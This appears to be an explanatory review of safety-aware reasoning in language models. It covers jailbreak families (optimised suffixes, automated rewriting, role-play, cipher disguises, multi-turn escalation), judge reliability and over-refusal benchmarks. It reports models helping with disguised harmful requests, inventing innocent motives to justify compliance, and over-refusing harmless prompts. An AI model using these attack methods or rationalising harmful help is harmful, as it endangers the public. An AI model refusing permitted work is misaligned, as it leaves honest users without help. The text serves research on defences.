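# Safety-aware reasoning in language models: its effect on jailbreaks and on helpfulness

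## Jailbreaks, refusals and reasoning about harm

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and some of what it learns could be used to hurt people, such as how a poison acts or how a fraudster wins trust. The companies behind public models such as ChatGPT and Claude therefore add safety training, a later stage that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. One proposed defence, called safety-aware reasoning, is to have the model work out in words whether a request could cause harm before it answers. Researchers disagree about how far this stops jailbreaks and how much it hinders people with legitimate requests.

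### How models learn to refuse

Developers usually combine three kinds of training to teach refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written examples, such as a harmful request followed by a polite refusal. In preference optimisation, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes that answer more probable and the other less probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader is often a second model trained on human judgements.

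For years, safety training taught models to make a yes-or-no decision. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes earlier ChatGPT models as either complying in full or refusing, depending on how harmful the prompt looked. This works well enough for openly harmful prompts but badly for a question that a schoolchild and a bomb-maker might both ask.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes the failures of safety training to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Models also learn to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these objectives outweigh safety. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of languages, codes and formats than safety training does, so a harmful request in an unusual form can draw on abilities that safety training didn't cover. Attacks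 based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts the researchers tried, against models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The researchers doubted that scale alone would help, since a larger model has more abilities that safety training can miss.

Newer models refuse openly harmful requests far more reliably, but that reliability doesn't carry over to disguised ones. In a survey of jailbreaks in the age of AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, which gave harmful help on 3.67% of openly harmful prompts. Across nine jailbreak methods, the rate averaged 34%, and the most effective method reached 76%. The openly harmful and disguised prompts came from different collections, so the comparison is rough, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

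### The main families of jailbreak

In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak formally. An attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful prompt P, and the model M answers the altered prompt. The attack succeeds if a judge finds that the answer, M(T(P)), fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares the answer with the original prompt because the altered one may look nothing like it. Xu and colleagues sort the known transformations into seven types. Five broader families cover nearly all of them.

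Optimised text comes from a search program that changes characters or words in a prompt, keeps the changes that make a harmful answer more likely, and repeats. The best-known example, GCG, adds a string that looks like gibberish. These searches usually need the model's internal numbers, which an attacker can get for openly published models but not for ChatGPT. Automated rewriting needs only a chat window. In PAIR, for example, a second language model rephrases the request, reads the refusal and tries again.

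Role-play is an older method, and people can write the prompts by hand. The prompt asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules, or sets the request inside a story. Users were sharing such prompts on social media soon after ChatGPT's release. Disguised tasks hide the request inside another task, such as completing code or decoding a cipher. Long conversations start innocently and escalate in small steps, each building on the model's earlier replies. *JailMeter* (2026) lists a variant that splits a request across several turns into fragments that each look harmless. Attackers also combine these methods. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests such combinations, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together.

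There is no reason to expect reasoning to help equally against all five. A disguise works best on a model that responds without recognizing what the hidden text asks for, and a model that first writes the request out plainly can then judge it. It is much less obvious why longer reasoning would protect against a false but coherent story about who is asking and why.

### What counts as safety-aware reasoning

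A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Most chat models will produce one if the user asks them to think step by step. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, writes a long one without being asked because its developers have trained it to. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, point out that the two kinds of model have nearly the same structure. The difference comes from further training through supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning that rewards correct results, or both.

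Safety-aware reasoning is readable text in which a model assesses the possible harm of a request or of its own draft before giving its final answer. Internal activity that tracks danger doesn't count, and neither does a warning added at the end of an answer. A model that considers the risk, finds it slight and helps has still reasoned about safety, so a refusal isn't required. Ordinary models can produce this kind of text when prompted, as well as reasoning models.

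Models often reason about harm in plain sentences. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) gives examples such as "what if this information is used for something malicious?" OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives a fuller example, in which a user encoded a request for help hiding payments from the police and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the text, identified the encoding as an attempt to get round the rules, went through the relevant policy and refused. In *Reasoning-to-Defend*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models to end each step of reasoning by labelling it as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking.

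### One question, four responses

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave. One of its examples is a user who asks which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined.

A bare refusal contains only an apology. The model has matched the question to a forbidden type, and someone who wanted to clean a bathroom safely learns nothing from the reply.

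An outside filter is a separate program that reads the question, or the finished answer, and blocks it or lets it through. The model that writes the answer need not consider harm. Filters differ widely in how often they reject harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an updated version of the company's filter raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38%, an increase too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Mia and colleagues found that a filter called Prompt Guard let no harmful answer through on a standard set of prompts, but also rejected all 250 harmless prompts in the set.

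General reasoning, by contrast, may never address danger to anyone. The reasoning covers which products people keep at home, which pairs react and how to order the list, and the model then writes a thorough answer. That answer could be excellent for this question, but a model reasoning in the same way would be just as thorough if asked for detailed steps to produce the gas.

In safety-aware reasoning, a model uses its chain of thought to consider who might be asking. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users asking which chemicals are dangerous to mix. A few may mean harm, but most are curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find anyway, so Claude can explain which chemicals to keep apart and why. It should be more hesitant if a user asks for step-by-step instructions for making a dangerous mixture, because that wording points more clearly to harm.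 Anthropic also says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse the help. This guidance describes how Anthropic wants Claude to reason, and testing is needed to show whether it does.

The last two responses can end in nearly the same answer to the household question, so an experimenter would have to read the reasoning or vary the request to tell them apart. Commercial products also combine a trained model with filters, so a filter may have blocked an attack without any contribution from the model's reasoning.

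### Four claims that can fail separately

The case for safety-aware reasoning rests on four claims, and each needs its own kind of test.

1. Models recognise harm. The term for this ability is risk awareness, and it shows in a model's answers when someone asks it to judge a prompt, or in its internal activity. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports safety-related signals inside models even while they are producing harmful text under a jailbreak.

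2. Explicit reasoning puts that recognition to use. There is certainly something to put to use. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, showed one small model 500 jailbreak prompts. It identified 84% of them as harmful when asked to judge, and withstood only 8% when asked to answer. The distance between two such figures is the recognition gap, and the claim is that reasoning narrows it.

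3. Attacks then succeed less often. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that a judge decides have produced a harmful answer. A low rate against old prompts says little about an attacker who has studied the defence.

4. Honest users lose little. The obvious loss is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Anthropic, which holds that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, also worries about watered-down help, needless warnings and unfounded suspicion of the person asking. Slower answers and weaker ordinary skills belong on the bill too.

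A model can become harder to jailbreak without reasoning better about harm. If training on safety reasoning halves a model's attack success rate, the reasoning may be responsible, or the training may have made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including those from honest users. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter needs a comparison model trained on the same requests and refusals without the reasoning. Recognition could also be the limiting factor, because a model that doesn't recognize the danger in a request can't reason about it, however long its reasoning is.

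### The case for expecting the opposite

Some researchers expect reasoning to make models less safe, which is plausible. Most reasoning training rewards a model for finding a way to complete the task, and a harmful request is also a task. A long chain of thought also gives the model room to make excuses for complying. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes models that, after training on mathematics or code, invented innocent purposes for harmful requests when the user had suggested none.

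Wang and colleagues, who surveyed papers up to the end of June 2025, found further reasons for concern. Better reasoning lets a model decode harder ciphers, so attackers have more ways to hide harmful requests. When a reasoning model does comply, its answer tends to be more detailed and therefore more useful for causing harm. The written reasoning may also not be what produced the answer, since models sometimes reach a conclusion first and justify it afterwards. If that happens with judgements of harm, writing carefully about risk would not make the model's answers safer. Wang and colleagues thought it hard to conclude that reasoning ability makes models safer, although OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini did better than the open reasoning models of the time.

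Much of this evidence comes from models trained to reason about things other than harm. It therefore counts more against the hope that intelligence automatically brings safety than against training models to reason about harm. But a model trained this way can still misjudge who might be asking, and a jailbreak that supplies a respectable motive targets that judgment.

### From reminders to trained reasoning

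The forerunners of safety-aware reasoning were reminders, which state a rule but ask for no analysis. Self-Reminder, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2023, places the user's prompt between two instructions, the first of which begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT" in the wording that *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reproduces. In February 2024, *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024) outlined a defence called SelfDefend and reported manual checks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A separate prompting method, Intention Analysis, had the model examine the purpose of a request before responding. Safety reasoning reached commercial models in late 2024. OpenAI (2024) stated in its system card for o1, updated on 5 December, that the model could reason about the company's safety policies while handling a risky prompt. Two weeks later it described the training behind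 this, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and how to reason over them. Zhu and colleagues brought trained safety reasoning to small open models in February 2025. Other academic groups adapted OpenAI's method by taking the example reasoning from a different, stronger model, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) recounts. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved its safety training away from the choice between complying and refusing and towards the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules. In January 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote in *STAR-S* that identifying which form of safety reasoning actually defends against jailbreaks was still a key problem, and one too hard to solve by writing the reasoning out by hand.

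## How jailbreak success and helpfulness are measured

The attack success rate is the percentage of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. It doesn't depend only on the model, though papers usually quote it as if it did. It also depends on which requests the researchers chose, how they disguised them, how many tries they allowed and who or what decided that an answer was harmful. The judge is nearly always a program, because people can't read thousands of answers for every experiment.

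### Three kinds of judge

The simplest way to measure jailbreak success is to search each answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and count every answer without one as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with human ratings of 1,361 answers, each scored from 0 to 1. Phrase matching scored the answers 0.48 too high on average, and its ranking of the 17 jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). Many jailbreaks stop a model from refusing but also make its answers worse. An earlier paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried it, the full answers contained no usable information about explosives.

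A trained classifier is a language model further trained to sort harmful answers from harmless ones. A model grader is a general chat model that receives written instructions and returns a verdict. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared both kinds with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that has its own classifier. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also called harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. People called about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the success rate each judge would have produced.

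| Judge | Kind | Precision | Recall | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | trained classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | model grader | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | model grader | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | model grader | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

All three graders were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so these results may not hold for model graders in general. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders, some of them much stronger, label the same 900 answers as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, or from 12.2% to 24.8% without the three weakest graders. The weak graders tended to label an answer as evasive when the harmful content was part of a story or a historical account. On a second set of 900 answers, one of the weak graders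 found no compliance but still agreed with the reference grader on 78% of the set, because most of the answers were plain refusals. High overall agreement is therefore poor evidence that a grader can recognise a successful jailbreak.

A human audit in *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found the opposite error, in which automated judges flag harmless answers as harmful. Biroli attacked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 harmful prompts, and ran two automated judges on the four million answers. Biroli then labelled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and set aside 37 as unclear. After weighting the labels by how common each combination of verdicts was, Biroli found that only 14% of the answers flagged by Granite-Guardian-3.0-2B were harmful (interval 9% to 23%), compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier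 (70% to 86%) and 88% of those flagged by both (79% to 93%).

Granite's 14% partly reflects how rare harmful answers were. If a judge wrongly flags 4 in every 100 harmless answers, those errors are a small share of all flagged answers when half of the answers are harmful, but most of them when nearly every answer is a refusal. This is a problem for research on defences, because the better a defence works, the larger the share of the remaining jailbreak "successes" that may be judge errors.

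The judges also missed some harmful answers. Of 96 labelled answers that both had passed, 3 were harmful, or 3% (1% to 9%). At that rate, the 3.8 million answers that both judges passed would include more than 100,000 harmful ones, compared with roughly 29,000 harmful answers that at least one judge caught. Three answers are too few for a reliable estimate, and Biroli counted even partial or degraded help as harmful.

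In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers to jailbreak attempts that an automated judge had already flagged. Only 1,437 of the labels (22%) rated the answer harmful. When they tested four other judges on a balanced selection from this set, accuracy was close to chance. The judges are probably more accurate in ordinary use, because the selection contained no easy refusals. Schwinn and colleagues, like Gao, recommend multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. For a judge with 79% precision, a reported rate of 30% would become about 24%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers the judge missed. To correct for those as well, researchers must divide by recall, which they can estimate only by having people read answers the judge did not flag.

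### StrongREJECT and the strongest attacks

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT to measure how useful an answer would be to an attacker. It has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. They chose prompts that the major models refused when asked plainly, and whose answers a person could check. A grader model reasons in writing about each answer, records whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

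score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and both ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies with a specificity of 0.75 and a convincingness of 0.25 scores 0.5, while incoherent rambling scores 0, the same as a refusal. An average of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of attacks succeeded. It could equally come from 60% of attacks producing half-useful answers. In the comparison with human ratings, the scores were off by 0.08 on average.

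Jailbreak evaluations can count convincing but false answers as successes. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers in which models deliberately gave false information that looked harmful instead of refusing. The StrongREJECT method counted 95.5% of these answers as successful jailbreaks. Their own method, which checks each step by web search and then checks the order of the steps, still counted 42.2%. It also rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of sampled answers that earlier benchmarks had labelled as successes, on three of the four benchmarks tested.

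Part of this disagreement is about what "harmful" means. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to count an attempt to comply as harmful even if, for example, the malicious code wouldn't run. This definition suits a developer who wants to know whether refusal training withstood the jailbreak. Someone estimating the danger to the public needs a stricter definition that counts a response as harmful only if its instructions would work. A comparison of a model before and after a defence can use either definition, as long as it uses the same one both times.

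An average over many jailbreaks also hides the few that work best, and an attacker needs only one. Goodness@0.1 addresses this problem. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) defines this measure as a model's safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt, where 1 is the best score. If a model resists 36 of 40 jailbreaks on every prompt and fails completely against the other four, its attack success rate is 10%, but its goodness@0.1 is zero. The measure still covers only jailbreaks that the researchers prepared in advance.

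### Three meanings of "without hurting helpfulness"

A claim that a defence preserves helpfulness can mean that the model refuses harmless requests no more often than before, that it scores as well on capability benchmarks, or that its ordinary answers are as good. Researchers test these separately, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

Over-refusal needs a different judge from harm. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a harm classifier correctly labels a needless refusal as safe, and so misses the problem. Phrase matching is poor at detecting harm but works fairly well for over-refusal, because the question is whether the model refused. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that phrase matching differed from GPT-4's verdicts by 2.4% on one model and 1.2% on another.

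The best-known test of over-refusal is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. *XSTest* counts full refusals separately from partial ones, in which a model objects but still answers. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%.

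OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 borderline prompts. Cui and colleagues had one model write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless lookalikes, then used three other models to remove any that were still harmful. The benchmark also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and a separate set of 600 openly toxic prompts. Refusal rates on the hard subset are higher than users would normally see, because the researchers selected those prompts for causing refusals.

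Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a benchmark of the same name that measures both harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts. Experts wrote 500 public attack prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of it. Each attack prompt has four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain. Three models judge the tested model's answer on these questions by majority vote, and the risk score is the average share of "yes" verdicts. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts the tested model refuses. The two scores can rank models differently. In Scale AI's table of September 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13 and an over-refusal score of 21, while DeepSeek-R1 had 74 and 0.5.

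Models that refuse more toxic prompts also tend to refuse more safe ones. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the correlation between the two was 0.89. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports 0.84 on newly generated prompts. These are correlations between models, so they don't prove that every defence must cause over-refusal, but they are a reason to test every defence on harmless prompts as well.

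Capability benchmarks contain mathematics problems, programming tasks or general-knowledge questions, usually with answers that a program can check. Almost none of these questions look dangerous, so their scores may not reflect unnecessary refusals. A model that refused every question containing the word "kill" could keep its full score in mathematics while refusing to explain how to kill weeds or a frozen process.

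The quality of ordinary answers is harder to measure, because a request for advice or a letter has no single correct response. Researchers can ask people, or another model, to compare answers from before and after the defence. An over-refusal test can't replace these comparisons. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt as compliance "regardless of how accurate or relevant the answer is", so a vague answer full of warnings could count. A defence could make everyday advice worse without changing refusals or mathematics scores.

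*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports mixed results for two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Neither produced unsafe answers to direct harmful requests, but refusals on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 41.2% for one and 36.4% for the other.

Filters in commercial products block prompts in addition to those the model refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a filter outside the model blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench's hard prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal, and changing the model's reasoning would not have removed that share.

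### Tests that no longer separate models

XSTest is saturated for leading models, meaning they score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that the models themselves wrote refusals to between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts, and to no more than 1.7% of prompts on two similar tests, OKTest and CoCoNot. The same study found refusal rates from 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, which leaves plenty of room to compare models.

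Stanford's AIMS lab, which keeps a catalogue of benchmarks, marks *XSTest*, *HarmBench* and *SORRY-Bench* as saturated. The HarmBench entry uses scores from direct requests without jailbreaks, so it doesn't imply that models now withstand attacks. AIMS lists OR-Bench's status as unknown. FORTRESS still has room for higher scores on its attack prompts, but little on its harmless ones. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) reports that its new model received a safety score of 67.0 out of 100 on the attack prompts and scored 96.4 on the harmless ones.

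Saturated tests can still reveal a large loss of helpfulness, as the jump to 41.2% on XSTest shows, but they are much worse at ruling out a modest one. *SSP-Bench* compared models' XSTest results with their over-refusal on freshly generated prompts and found no reliable relationship, so a defence that adds no refusals on XSTest may still add them on other prompts.

### What two percentage points can cost

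In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives one million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks. If a defence cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 5%, harmful answers fall by 250, from 300 to 50.

The same defence raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by two percentage points. If the rise applies to all 999,000 harmless requests, it adds about 20,000 refusals, or 80 for each harmful answer prevented. If it applies only to harmless requests that look risky, and these make up 2% of the total (about 20,000), it adds about 400 refusals, or fewer than two for each harmful answer prevented.

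A results table could show a two-point rise in either case. The harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench all look risky, so a two-point rise there corresponds to the 400. To rule out the 20,000, researchers need a sample of everyday requests, such as the conversations Anthropic used to check its filter. Cui and colleagues note that ordinary prompts drawn at random rarely cause refusals, which makes 400 the more likely figure for most models, though a crude defence could be an exception. Whether 80 refusals are too many also depends on the harm prevented. Withholding a working plan for a weapon would justify far more refusals than withholding an insulting poem.

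### What fifty attempts can achieve

Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each jailbreak attempt has a 5% chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance that 50 in a row fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Biroli found that some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, so real attempts aren't independent. Suppose half of all requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half can never succeed. The average is still 5%, but 50 attempts break only about half of the requests. If instead 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, 50 attempts break no more requests than one attempt does. For a given average, such differences always make the simple calculation's result too high. Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt may have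 a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, unless the company has blocked the account by then.

Repeated attempts also increase the chance of a false alarm, because many studies count a request as broken if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has about a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless answers. Schwinn and colleagues compared attacks on one small model, Gemma-3-1B. An attack that samples many altered prompts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

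## Whether models recognise the harm they assist with

In tests, most models label jailbreak prompts as harmful far more often than they refuse them. But few of these tests included harmless prompts, so the scores may partly reflect a tendency to label everything harmful. Models also fail to recognise some jailbreaks even when asked.

### Judging a prompt and answering it

In May 2025, Ding and colleagues tested five open models on 500 prompts from ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a harmful request and hides it in a task such as completing a table. Each model judged whether the prompts were harmful and also answered them, and a GPT model decided whether the answers were harmful. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, identified 84% of the jailbreak prompts but withstood only 8%. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the share of each model's harmful answers that were responses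 to prompts it had identified as harmful.

| Model | Identified as harmful | Resisted | Identified but helped | Missed but resisted | Harmful answers to identified prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 2.2% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | 1.0% | over 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 0.6% | 88% |
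| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 12.6% | 56% |

The gap between how often a model recognises harm and how often it resists assisting with it ranges from 14 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B to 79 for Qwen2.5-72B. In both families, the larger model was better at recognising harm but not reliably better at resisting. From the smaller Llama model to the larger, recognition rose from 67% to 92% while resistance fell from 53% to 35%.

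In Qwen2.5-7B, recognising that a prompt is harmful seems almost unconnected to refusing it. The model resisted 27 of the 420 prompts it could identify as harmful (6%) and 11 of the 80 it couldn't (14%). Llama-3.1-8B, as one would expect, resisted more of the prompts it identified (60%) than of those it missed (38%).

The gap also depends on the attack. Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest gap on ReNeLLM, but with DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, it identified 100% of the prompts and resisted 34%, a gap of 66 points.

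Every prompt in these recognition tests was harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%. Qwen2.5-72B may be very good at recognising harm, or it may label any odd-looking prompt harmful when asked about safety. Distinguishing the two would have required harmless requests in the same disguises, such as a half-finished table about baking bread. Without them, the recognition figures could be too high by an unknown amount, though the low resistance figures don't have this problem.

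### What a jailbreak changes inside the model

A model represents text as lists of numbers, called hidden states. Ding and colleagues compared the hidden states of three models on 100 harmless prompts, 100 openly harmful ones and 100 jailbreaks from four attack methods. For each prompt, they took the hidden state at the last position in the model's final layer, compressed it to two numbers and plotted it as a point. They then fitted the line that best separated the harmless prompts from the openly harmful ones.

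The harmful and harmless prompts separated easily. The jailbreak prompts had shifted towards the harmless side, although they contained harmful requests. When the researchers added an instruction to judge the prompt, they moved back towards the harmful side. The researchers concluded that a model mistakes jailbreaks for harmless requests while answering, and that the instruction helps it recognise the harm again.

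The final layer's hidden state at the last position determines the next word the model writes. Openly harmful prompts usually lead to words such as "I cannot", and harmless ones to the start of an answer. The line may therefore merely separate prompts the model will refuse from prompts it will answer, in which case the plot restates the recognition gap without explaining it. The researchers also report the instruction's effect only on jailbreaks, so harmless prompts might have moved in the same direction.

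In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues deleted words from jailbreak prompts one at a time to see which deletions most affected the output. They then measured how much of the original harmful request appeared among the 15 most influential words. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this overlap was 0.16 when the model was answering and 0.33 when it was judging. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.21 to 0.30. In one example, words such as "create" and "summarize" mattered most while the model was answering, and "stealing" and "hacking" ranked high only when it was judging. This fits the idea that a disguise works by directing the model to the outer task. The researchers used this finding to design SAGE, a defensive prompt that has the model judge each request before answering it.

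### Models re-reading their own failures

In *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-8B (a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model). When a model gave a harmful answer, the researchers showed it the prompt again with its own chain of thought and asked whether it had considered safety adequately. The models found the risk in 44.79% to 100% of these cases. The researchers call this ability latent safety awareness because the models have it but don't use it when answering.

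The 100% figure for Qwen3-8B is based on one prompt, since the model's attack success rate on the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest was 0.5%. DeepSeek-8B failed much more often, so its results are more informative. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Prompt set | Harmful answers (share of all prompts) | Risk found on re-reading (share of harmful answers) | Harmful answer and risk missed (share of all prompts) |
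|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 20.0% | 87.5% | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 35.2% | 82.0% | 6.3% |
| HEx-PHI | 44.0% | 69.7% | 13.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 49.9% | 44.8% | 27.6% |

Miao and colleagues write that the recognition rate was always higher than the attack success rate. This is wrong for DeepSeek-8B on WildJailbreak, where the recognition rate was 44.8% and the attack success rate was 49.9%. The comparison also has no clear meaning, because the attack success rate is a share of all prompts, while the recognition rate is a share of successful attacks alone. If a model failed on two prompts in a thousand and afterwards recognised the harm in one of them, its recognition rate would be 50%, or 250 times its attack success rate, even though it missed half of its failures.

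The fairest comparison is with the last column of the ReNeLLM table, which also gives a share of harmful answers and ranges from 56% to 100%. The lowest figure in each study comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model or a reasoning model derived from it, so small models of this family may be poor at recognising harm. However, the studies used different attacks, and DeepSeek-8B also had its own reasoning to help it.

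DeepSeek-8B missed the risk in more than half of its failures on WildJailbreak, the only one of the four sets made up of disguised prompts. The high recognition rates come from openly harmful requests, where harm is easiest to recognise and a jailbreak defence can add the least.

This experiment didn't include harmless prompts either. The question was also leading, since models were asked whether their safety thinking had been adequate only in cases where it hadn't. A model that always admitted fault would have scored 100%. Miao and colleagues did test for needless refusals, but only after training the models with a method called Safe Trigger, so the models' false-alarm rate before that training remains unknown.

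### Reading the signal with probes

Asking a model to judge whether a prompt is harmful changes the prompt, and therefore what the model is doing. Researchers can avoid this by using a probe, a small classifier they train on the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether a prompt is harmful. The model processes the prompt as usual.

Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, trained probes on attention heads, the components of a model that gather information from earlier parts of the text. For a head with activity *a* at the last position of the prompt, the probe's estimate of the probability of harm is

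p = σ(w · a + b)

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues kept the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate on held-out prompts and averaged their estimates.

Probes on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 91.9% accuracy across 13 test sets, almost the same as the 92.0% GPT-5-mini achieved when asked to classify the prompts. Many of the sets contained harmless prompts, so this is better evidence of recognition than the two questioning experiments. The probes were right on 92.9% of XSTest's mix of safe and unsafe prompts and on 99% of the harmless but alarming prompts in OKTest. Evidently, probes can use a small model's internal activity to distinguish many harmful requests from harmless lookalikes.

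The signal was also present in models without working refusals. Song and colleagues trained probes on several variants of Llama-3.1-8B, including an "uncensored" one and one that its makers had trained on forbidden material. Many of the probes had weights that were more similar across the variants than chance would explain. The researchers infer that models learn to recognise harm in pretraining and that later training doesn't erase it. As weaker evidence, they point out that over 45% of the uncensored model's answers to harmful prompts were refusals or only "slightly helpful", but a small model can give a slightly helpful answer because it lacks the knowledge.

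The threshold for acting on a signal affects both how much harm the signal prevents and how many honest users it inconveniences. Song and colleagues used the probe score to push the model's output towards refusal. When they lowered the score at which the push began from 0.4 to 0.15, Llama-3.1-8B refused 47 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, up from 14.

These probes read the prompt before the answer begins. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* looks for recognition while the model is writing. The researchers had noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer. Their method, SafeProbing, pauses the model partway through, appends the words "Note that this is" and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The measure is the average loss over the *n* pieces of text in that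 phrase:

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(next piece | prompt, answer so far, "Note that this is", earlier pieces)

A low value means the phrase seems a natural continuation. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers tended to have lower values than harmless ones. The two groups overlapped much less when compared by the lowest value reached during writing than by the value at the end. In an example with a ReNeLLM prompt, the signal was clearest immediately after the harmful passage and then faded.

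Even so, the groups overlapped enough that the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to separate them further before using it as a defence. With the copy checking its answers, Qwen2.5-7B withstood 95.1% of jailbreaks on average, compared with 31.0% without a defence. That result depends on the extra training and on an external rule that stops the answer, so it is weak evidence of what the original model could do by itself.

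### Why a readable signal may go unused

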